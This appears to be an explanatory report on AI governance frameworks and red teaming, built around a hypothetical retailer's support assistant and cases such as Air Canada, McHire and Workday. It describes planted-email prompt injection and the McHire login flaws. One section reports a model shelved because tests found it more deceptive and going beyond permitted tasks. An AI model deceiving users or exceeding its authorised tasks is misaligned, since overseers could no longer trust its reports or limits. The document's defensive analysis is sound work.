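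Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary of the profile, reports NIST's view that current tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or unlike real use. NIST suggests red teaming and field testing as remedies. For the retailer, a field test might mean letting 50 real customers use the assistant while an employee checks every refund. This could reveal that honest customers misunderstand the assistant's advice, which a week of testing with hostile emails would not.

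NIST is revising version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the framework's page. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. A retailer that builds its programme on the framework should record which version it used.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. Unlike the NIST framework, it supports certification by outside auditors.

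The standard requires an organisation to assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, and assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. The organisation must then audit itself, have senior management review the results, and correct what isn't working. An annex contains 38 controls for areas such as data, suppliers and event logs. The organisation selects the ones it needs and must justify leaving out the rest. Designated managers must also approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, so an auditor can ask to see who gave these approvals.

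None of the controls requires red teaming by name. The closest is A.6.2.4, which requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its systems. The retailer could meet this control with a red-team exercise, or with ordinary functional tests if its risk assessment had overlooked attackers. A good auditor would probably question that risk assessment, but a less careful one might only confirm that the planned tests took place.

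A certificate also covers the management system, not the assistant. The retailer could hold one while its order service was disclosing addresses, as long as it had working procedures for finding and correcting such faults. The certificate gives a corporate buyer evidence that an outsider has checked those procedures, but the buyer would still need the red-team report to learn whether the assistant resists planted emails.

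### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and it can apply to a British retailer that offers its assistant to customers in the EU. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems and requires transparency about some others. Suppliers of general-purpose models, like the one the retailer rents, have separate duties.

Classification depends on what a system is for. According to the National Law Review's summary, the high-risk fields listed in Annex III of the Act include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The program that sorts CVs falls under employment. An assistant that answers questions about kettles and pays small refunds is almost certainly not high-risk, but it could become so if the retailer also let it decide which customers may have credit.

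This ranking differs greatly from a security team's. The support assistant reads strangers' mail and moves money, so a red team would want to attack it before the CV program. The Act gives more weight to people's safety and rights, and an unfair job rejection can matter far more to someone than a misdirected £90.

For high-risk systems, most duties fall on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. Attack testing is relevant to several of them:

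- **Risk management (Article 9):** the provider has to test the system before release against measures it defined beforehand, and the remaining risk must be acceptable.
- **Cybersecurity (Article 15):** the system has to withstand attempts to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address poisoned data, poisoned models, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality.
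- **Quality management (Article 17):** the provider needs written procedures for testing, and a framework that makes named staff accountable.
- **Monitoring after release (Article 72):** the provider has to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life.

These articles don't explicitly require a red team, but a provider would probably struggle to show that an LLM application met Article 15 without attacking it. A retailer that only uses a CV program is a deployer, so it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the program, and monitor its operation.

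Article 55 expressly requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The providers of these models must conduct and document the tests. The duty therefore falls on the retailer's model supplier, and the tests cover the model without the retailer's refund tool, documents or permissions.

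A European Union amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system intended for something else if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Authorities judging these safeguards must consider how people might foreseeably get around them. A clothes shop that builds a virtual fitting room would therefore have good reason to commission a red team, since repeated attempts by testers are the obvious way to learn whether the system can reproducibly generate such images.

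### When the Act's rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. This section gives the revised dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
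| 2 August 2026 | The duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and the marking of AI-generated content by systems released before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the fields in Annex III, such as employment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that already come under certain EU safety laws |

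The delay changes little for the support assistant. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the delay doesn't cover systems that interact directly with people. The retailer must already make clear to EU customers that the chat is automated, unless this is obvious. It must also help its staff understand the assistant, though the amended Act doesn't require it to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

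An older CV program could stay outside the high-risk rules for much longer. If its model and type are on the market before 2 December 2027, the rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for systems used by private employers. Some providers may therefore put off a redesign that would make their product safer.

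### The three frameworks side by side

The table shows where each framework covers each part of a governance programme. The numbers refer to NIST's subcategories, clauses and annex controls of the ISO standard, and articles of the Act.

| Part | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Govern 1.6 | Scope and resource records (4.3, A.4) | Registration of many systems in an EU database (49) |
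| Named owner | Govern 2.1 | 5.3, A.3.2 | 17 |
| Risk classification | Govern 1.3 | 6.1.2 | 6 |
| Power to approve or stop | Manage 1.1 and 2.4 | Deployment plan (A.6.2.5) | Assessment before release (43), human ability to interrupt (14) |
| Residual risk | Manage 1.4 | 6.1.3 | 9 |
| Suppliers and data | Govern 6, Manage 3 | A.7, A.10 | 10, 25 |
| Impact assessment | Map 5 | 6.1.4, A.5 | 27, for some deployers |
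| Monitoring | Manage 4.1 | 9.1, A.6.2.6 | 26, 72 |
| Incident response | Manage 4.3 | A.8.4 | 73 |
| Independent audit | Measure 1.3 | 9.2, and certification | Outside assessment of some systems (43) |
| Retirement | Govern 1.7 | No control of its own | No general procedure, but providers keep documents for ten years (18) |
| **Adversarial testing** | Measure 2.7 | Possible under A.6.2.4 | Implied by 9 and 15 |

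Retirement gets the least attention. Only NIST lists it separately, so a retailer that follows the ISO standard or the Act would have to write most of its own procedure for shutting down an assistant.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of products with digital elements, which include software as well as devices. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting.

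The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the reporting deadlines. A manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability has 24 hours from that point to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. The manufacturer must send the reports through one online platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. Constantin gives the maximum penalty as €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover.

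Red-team findings don't trigger this reporting deadline. The EU Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has exploited "without permission of the system owner". The retailer's testers have permission, so an address leak that only they have found goes on the repair list. If the logs show that a stranger used the same flaw last week, the retailer may have to report it.

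Whether it must do so depends on how the customer gets the software. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's account of the Commission's July 2026 guidance, explains that an app installed on a phone is a product, but a web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports a product's functions.

If the retailer offers its assistant inside a free shopping app in the EU, it is probably the app's manufacturer, because it markets the app under its own name to support its sales. The chat server counts as part of the product if the retailer designed it or had it designed, and if the app would lose a function without it. An attack that exploits a flaw in that server could therefore trigger the duty. The same attack would probably trigger no duty under this law if the retailer offered the chat only on an ordinary website.

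The planted email in the sample finding is even further from the Act's scope. There, an employee was using the assistant to work through the support mail. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary of the guidance, reports that a manufacturer's internal systems, such as its customer-management software, don't count as part of a product. The rented model is probably outside the scope too, because the Act excludes cloud services that the manufacturer wasn't responsible for designing.

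The law applies to products because a flaw in software that thousands of people have installed exposes all of them, and the manufacturer is in the best position to warn them and issue a repair. When the retailer gives its assistant an employee's access to orders, it makes a choice about its own deployment, so no other company needs a patch for it. Constantin draws the same contrast between products and the way an organisation deploys an agent.

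This is sensible product law, but it leaves the most common agent problems largely to other rules. A leak of a customer's address is just as dangerous when it happens through a website. Data-protection law covers some of these problems. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, the retailer generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a leak of personal data, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The retailer might not have to report an improper refund to any regulator if it exposed nobody's data.

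Two of the Act's later requirements would change how the retailer tests its app. From December 2027, manufacturers must test their products regularly and check whether new threats call for new tests. Orrick reports that mechanically repeating the same tests won't be enough, so sending the same 500 known attacks every night would fail unless somebody kept the set up to date.

The manufacturer also loses some freedom to accept risk. According to Orrick, it must judge risks against the level of security that the law requires, and can't rely on its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. The directors may accept a few improper refunds as a business loss, but they can't use the same reasoning to release an app with inadequate security.

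If a high-risk AI system is also a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that Act's security requirements can count towards compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act. A company subject to both Acts can therefore use much of the same evidence for both.

### OWASP's governance documents

OWASP's page on AI risk management recommends the LLM Top 10 for security and refers readers to NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 for governance structures and to the EU AI Act for legal duties. OWASP also tells organisations to give every system's risks a clear owner and to assess them before launch. It doesn't offer its risk lists as a governance programme, so a company that only works through the ten risks hasn't followed its advice.

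OWASP's mappings to other frameworks make it easier to combine these sources. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Identifying and tackling the risks of Gen AI systems and applications* page, the mappings connect OWASP's risks to governance and compliance frameworks as well as security ones. But they start from security risks, so they are unlikely to lead a reader to duties unrelated to attacks, such as consulting staff before the assistant changes their jobs.

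OWASP's *LLM Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist* goes further and covers several of the eleven parts, at least as prompts for action. Its subjects include data governance, the origin of models, access controls, monitoring and regulation, according to OWASP GenAI Security, an index of the project's publications. The checklist also includes keeping an inventory of AI tools and their owners, and recording who is responsible and who is accountable. However, version 1.1 dates from 2024, more than a year before OWASP's list for agents.

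The same index describes a *Threat Defense COMPASS* with step-by-step response playbooks for different kinds of threat. The retailer could adapt one for a planted email and add the name of the person who can shut down the mail intake.

In June 2026 OWASP added a maturity framework for agents, the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that the model is meant to close the gap between the agents organisations deploy and the governance those agents need. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who co-led the report containing the model, said most organisations "are deploying agents faster than they can govern them."

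Saleme's *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* describes a maturity model with two scales. One measures deployment, from AT0, where staff use AI tools without approval, to AT5, where an organisation builds its own agents and controls their identities, tools and limits. The other measures governance. At Level 0 governance is improvised, and at Level 3 the organisation treats agents as critical infrastructure, enforces rules in code, and has kill switches and live monitoring.

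The retailer built its own assistant, which puts it at AT5. If its only rules for the assistant were in an unenforced policy document, its governance would be near Level 0. The gap between the two would give the directors a useful warning that they would not get from a list of ten risks.

Saleme objects that the model leaves out who validated an organisation's claims about itself. The omission is serious because a manager under pressure to launch can easily rate the company Level 3. An independent auditor could ask for the records of the last time someone used the kill switch. A red team could also check, on the test copy, whether the switch works during an attack.

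### The support assistant from proposal to retirement

Suppose the retailer had a full programme when somebody first proposed the support assistant. The table shows what red teaming and OWASP's guidance could have contributed at each stage.

| Stage | Question | From red teaming | From OWASP guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Should the assistant issue refunds at all? | Challenges to the plan, but **no test results** | The known dangers of giving a model such a tool |
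| Impact assessment | Which people could it harm, and how badly? | **Little** before there is a system to test | Types of harm, but **nothing** about these customers |
| Choice of supplier | Which model, and on what terms? | The supplier's attack success rates | Questions to ask and requirements to cite |
| Approval | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Demonstrated harms and success rates | **No** answer about how much risk to accept |
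| Monitoring | What should make staff act? | Whether they notice a test attack | Suggested controls and alerts |
| Incident | Who must act, and whom must they tell? | Help in finding the cause | Playbooks, but **no** authority to act |
| Audit | Does the programme work? | Reports and repeat tests | Requirements to check against |
| Retirement | What must the retailer delete, keep or switch off? | Whether old accounts still work | **Little** |

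The head of customer service makes the proposal and becomes the owner. OWASP's entry on excessive agency gives the directors a reason to question the refund tool, and they can use the retailer's accounts to help answer their questions. If nine refunds in ten are below £100, a £100 limit would keep most of the benefit and leave larger refunds to staff.

The impact assessment identifies who would be harmed if the assistant failed. A disclosed address would be an annoyance for most customers, but it could threaten the life of someone hiding from a violent former partner. The retailer's support staff may know that they have such customers, whereas an outside tester probably won't. The possible threat to life is a strong reason to rate the address leak "critical", even though each successful attack exposes only one person.

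For approval, the directors need to combine several kinds of evidence. Suppose the red team puts the success rate of attempted refund fraud at no more than 1 per cent. If 1,000 hostile emails arrived each month and each success cost £100, the expected loss would be at most

1,000 × 0.01 × £100 = £1,000 a month

Only the 1 per cent figure came from the testers. The figure of 1,000 emails is a guess until the assistant has been live for a while. Testing cannot determine whether a £1,000 loss is tolerable, because that depends on how much the assistant saves.

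The directors' written decision might accept refund losses of up to £1,000 a month for six months, but not any known way to obtain another customer's address. It should name the director who agreed to this and lapse if the model, prompt, tools or permissions change. Without an end date, a decision based on one week of testing could remain in force for years.

Once the assistant is live, monitoring can replace the guessed number of hostile emails with an actual count. If staff find 5,000 in the first month, the expected loss rises to as much as £5,000. The owner then has to restrict the assistant or ask the directors for a new decision. Another red-team exercise would help little, because the share of attacks that succeed hasn't changed.

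If a customer's address leaks, the engineer on duty turns off order lookup and saves the logs. The owner tells the data-protection officer, who decides whether the 72-hour deadline applies. If the leak came through the shopping app, the retailer may also have only 24 hours to send the first warning under the Cyber Resilience Act. The incident plan should already contain these duties, because staff can't work them out from scratch during an incident.

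The auditor later picks a few red-team findings and follows each one through the records. For the address leak, the auditor would look for the repair, the repeat test and the name of the person who allowed order lookup to resume. If someone had closed a finding without a repeat test, that would be a fault in the programme, even if the order service was now secure.

When the retailer eventually replaces the assistant, someone has to cancel its access to the payment service, delete its memories and search index, and get the model supplier to confirm what it has deleted. The retailer must keep some logs because customers may still dispute refunds. A tester can try the old passwords and keys to check that none still work.

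Customers may keep the old shopping app on their phones for years. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that a manufacturer must still report exploited vulnerabilities after it stops supporting a product. The retailer therefore needs a named person to receive reports of such vulnerabilities, even after the assistant's original owner has changed jobs.

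## Failures that testing and risk lists do not prevent

A director of the retailer might tell customers that its AI is governed because the company covered the OWASP list and passed a red team. Three real cases, involving an airline, a fast-food chain and a maker of hiring software, are a good test of that reasoning. The useful questions in each case are whether a red team would have found the problem, whether OWASP's list for LLM applications includes it, and who had to make a decision.

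### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight. According to the site's chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and then spent months asking for a partial refund.

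Nobody attacked Air Canada's chatbot, so a red team that looked only for attacks would have had no reason to find the error. A tester could have found it in minutes by asking ordinary questions and comparing the answers with the policy page. The closest entry on OWASP's current list is misinformation, but OWASP published its first list for LLM applications in August 2023, after the incident. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since Moffatt, the customer, consulted it nearly three weeks before ChatGPT came out. According to the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's small-claims decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked.

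By 8 February 2023, an Air Canada employee had admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline no longer needed a test to find the problem, but it still had to decide whether to compensate a customer who had relied on the answer. It refused the refund and later argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

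The tribunal called Air Canada's argument "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the standard of reasonable care matters to anyone planning tests. A company could offer regular checks of its chatbot's answers as some evidence of care, but evidence that the chatbot resisted many jailbreak attempts would have been almost useless against Moffatt's claim.

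### The McDonald's hiring chatbot

Most McDonald's franchisees in 2025 recruited staff through McHire, a website with a chatbot called Olivia from Paradox.ai. That June, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining it. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?* on ian.sh, they report that they first tried prompt injection, which failed because Olivia seemed limited to prepared replies.

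They then noticed a login link for the supplier's staff and guessed "123456" as both the username and the password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant. They could then open other applicants' records by changing a number in a request, because the software didn't check whether their account was allowed to see them. Programmers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR.

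Carroll and Curry put the number of exposed applicants at more than 64 million. But Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that most of the records were chats with no personal information, that the researchers viewed the details of five candidates, and that no other outsider had used the account. The researchers reported the flaws on 30 June, and the password stopped working within two hours. Paradox.ai confirmed the next day that it had fixed both flaws.

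A red team hired to attack only the Olivia chatbot could have correctly reported that it withstood prompt injection. A team allowed to attack the whole website might have found the login, but Paradox.ai admits that its own penetration tests had missed the problem. OWASP's LLM list includes the harm, sensitive information disclosure, but the causes were a weak password and a missing permission check. These are conventional web security flaws that would have been just as dangerous on a site with no chatbot.

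Paradox.ai concedes that it should have shut down the account, which nobody had logged in to since 2019. The company had tightened its password rules since then but had not applied them to this old account. An inventory with a named owner for every account would have made somebody responsible for closing it.

McDonald's told reporters that it holds suppliers to high data-protection standards and had ordered Paradox.ai to fix the problem immediately, according to Communications of the ACM. McDonald's could also have asked, before anything went wrong, which accounts could open applicants' records.

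### The lawsuit against Workday

Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued the company in 2023, and other applicants have joined the case. They allege that Workday's screening tools disadvantage people because of race, sex, age or disability. Workday denies this, and no court has yet decided whether it is true.

Judge Rita Lin has dismissed the intentional discrimination claims against Workday but kept the disparate impact claims, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Under disparate impact, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it harms one group much more than another, even if nobody intended it to.

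An ordinary red-team exercise is badly suited to finding this kind of harm. Suppose the retailer's CV program passes 300 of 1,000 applicants under 40, but only 210 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants over 40. The older group's pass rate is 70 per cent of the younger group's, yet each of the 790 rejections could look reasonable on its own. A tester might submit the same CV with two different birth dates and get identical scores, because the program could be reacting to something correlated with age, not to the birth date. The plaintiffs allege a similar effect for disability, arguing that the software can use gaps in employment history as a "proxy indicator", according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*.

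Finding a disparity like this requires many applicants' results and ages. Such disparities are not among the ten risks on OWASP's LLM list, although OWASP's separate testing guide covers bias.

It is also unclear who was responsible for which decisions. Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), and says the employers who use its software choose whom to reject. But in 2024 the court allowed the plaintiffs to sue Workday as an agent of those employers because its tools allegedly perform "a traditional hiring function of rejecting candidates at the screening stage", as quoted by the law firm Seyfarth.

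The current dispute is about whether the applicants can sue as a group. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains the plaintiffs' argument that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once for everyone whether the design discriminates. Workday replied on 10 November 2026 that two companies had built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each employer switches them on and configures them. It also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims, arguing that there is no evidence the software scored most of them. Judge Lin will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

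The answer would also affect how employers should test such software. If the design behaves the same way for every customer, one good test by the supplier could cover them all, but if Workday is right about the differences, an employer needs to test its own configuration on its own applicants.

Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is probably weak evidence that the software wasn't to blame, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been rejected and would likely report similar outcomes either way.

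Workday says it tests its products rigorously for bias, but its opponents can't examine the data, code or results because a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, that the testing was for legal advice, and that the company had not given the data to a regulator. The magistrate judge also held that Workday didn't waive the privilege by mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet. Judge Lin upheld the ruling on 24 June.

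*The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, treats the ruling as a model for other companies. Confidentiality may encourage a company to test more honestly, since its opponents can't use what it finds. But Workday also restricted the results to people who needed them for legal advice. A company that copied this arrangement could easily keep the results from the engineers who would have to fix a problem, and a retailer that bought the software would learn only that someone had tested it.

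### Six gaps

The cases point to six gaps that attack tests and risk lists can leave open. The table shows how each might appear at the retailer.

| Gap | Example at the retailer | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without an attacker | The assistant gives an honest customer the wrong refund deadline | Who checks its answers, and whether the retailer honours a wrong one |
| Unlawful or unwise purpose | The CV program works as designed but rejects far more older applicants | Whether to use the program at all |
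| Findings nobody must fix | The report on the address leak sits in a shared folder | Who must repair the leak, and by when |
| Systems nobody listed | A test copy with real customers' orders keeps running after the exercise | Who keeps the inventory and shuts systems down |
| Change after the test | The supplier adds a feature a week after the red team leaves | Which changes require a new test |
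| Testers who depend on the firm | The red team reports to the manager who wants to launch | Who hires the testers and sees their report unedited |

A company can red team its AI application and still change nothing. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "merely a performative exercise" if nobody tracks the problems, ranks them, fixes them and checks the fixes. They also accept that an organisation needn't fix everything its red team finds. That makes it more important to record each decision in writing, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the directors accepted a risk or forgot it.

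Business deals, as well as new models, can change software after it has been tested. Workday bought HiredScore in 2024 and could then offer its customers two more AI features. An employer that had thoroughly reviewed Workday's software in 2023 would not have known about them. The retailer's rule for repeating tests should therefore cover new features and new suppliers as well as new models.

A red team's lack of independence is harder to detect from its report. According to *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026), a red team is compromised if it reports to the person whose plan is under review, has a financial interest in the plan going ahead, or is forbidden to report that somebody denied it access. Letting managers edit the findings before the board sees them also compromises the team. Independent testers can still be wrong, and outside firms that want repeat business are not fully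 independent.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results can change a company's decisions even when its own employees run the tests. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as part of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

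The model had also improved in some ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. If OpenAI had asked only whether the new model was better overall, this gain might have outweighed the deception. But the company had standards for staying within authorised tasks and reporting honestly to the user, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

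A standard would have been of little use without someone with the authority to enforce it. The launch was already planned, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the news of its halt came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Press accounts quote Jain but don't identify who made the final decision. Whoever it was evidently had the authority to accept a considerable commercial cost because of a test result. By contrast, none of the six early red-team exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined led a company to withhold its model.

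The tests may not have been the only reason for OpenAI's decision. Since July, its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face and accessed an Australian health database, and the heads of AI companies were calling for slower development. A release that went badly would have been unusually embarrassing that month. Outsiders also can't judge how demanding OpenAI's standards are, because the company didn't say which two safety evaluations had gone worse than before.

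The retailer can still copy the arrangement. Before the next red-team exercise, its directors could write down that the assistant will not launch if any tested attack discloses another customer's address. They could then give the launch decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. If they choose the standard after seeing the results, they will be tempted to pick one the assistant has already met.

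### Red teaming the decision to deploy

A defender of red teaming could reply that these failures came from testing too late and too narrowly. Under the wider definition, red teaming can include challenging a plan before anyone builds it. A red team could then have asked Air Canada who would pay for a wrong answer, or asked an employer whether software should be ranking job applicants at all.

Janssen's July 2026 report develops this idea in detail as "strategic red teaming", in which a team tests the assumptions behind a plan to use AI rather than the finished system. The team asks whether the AI serves the organisation's purpose, which assumptions the plan rests on, and what would happen if a supplier failed. It also asks whether the finances could survive disappointing results, whether somebody is responsible for each legal duty, and who could explain, override or correct the system's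 decisions.

The team then grades the evidence for each assumption. For the retailer's CV program, part of the result might look like this invented example.

| Assumption | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The program saves recruiters time | A two-month trial in one department | Tested |
| Its scores predict who will do the job well | A sentence in the supplier's brochure | Asserted |
| A recruiter considers every rejection | Logs in which most reviews last three seconds | Contradicted |
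| The program doesn't disadvantage older applicants | Test results that the supplier won't release | Unknown |

In Janssen's scheme, if an assumption is contradicted, the board must redesign the plan, reject it or explicitly accept the risk. Missing evidence counts as a finding, so the supplier couldn't satisfy the board just by saying it had done some tests. The board records its decision, its reasons and the events that would require another review.

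This is the best reply to the criticism of red teaming, and it covers much of what attack tests leave out. It would work well for questioning the purpose of the CV program, and it might have led Air Canada to decide in advance who was responsible for its chatbot. But it would probably have missed the McDonald's password. Janssen reserves the method for major commitments because it takes a lot of work, and a company would not convene a board committee to review an old test account.

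There is also no evidence yet that the method works. Janssen acknowledges that nobody has tested it on real boards, and proposes experiments in which only some boards receive the red team's findings. Applying it to past failures such as Air Canada's is only a weak test, because it's easy to think of the right question once you know the answer. A finding shows how good the evidence for an assumption is, but according to the report it "does not establish compliance, safety, or legality".

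More fundamentally, the reply still depends on governance, which it might seem to replace. Janssen's red team works only if an independent committee commissions it, managers can't narrow its scope, and the board has to record a decision. If the retailer gave its red team the power to refuse a launch, the team would become part of the retailer's governance, and somebody else would have to check its judgement.

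### Governance without testing

Conversely, governance without testing may produce documents without improving security. Paradox.ai announced in February 2019 that it had passed security audits for ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, asked how the company had passed despite its poor password practices. Paradox.ai answered that in 2019 it hadn't held contractors to the same standards as its own staff, and that it has since changed this.

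The auditors may never have looked at the test account, so the fault may have been in the scope of the audits rather than the auditors' work. The exposure was the same for applicants either way. Carroll and Curry learned more by trying the login page than anyone could have learned from the certificates. They then had to email people at random to report the problem because they could find no public contact for security reports. Paradox.ai later promised to provide one, along with a bug bounty.

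Air Canada's bereavement page stated the policy correctly, so an auditor who read that page would have found nothing wrong. The chatbot misstated the policy, and an auditor would have had to question it to discover the error.

Testers can check the governance programme in the same practical way. Janssen calls this "governance red teaming". If the retailer's policy says a recruiter reviews every rejection, a tester could add 20 invented, highly qualified applicants to the program's rejections and count how many the recruiters reinstate. If they reinstate only three, the directors shouldn't count human review as a safeguard when they decide whether to keep the program.
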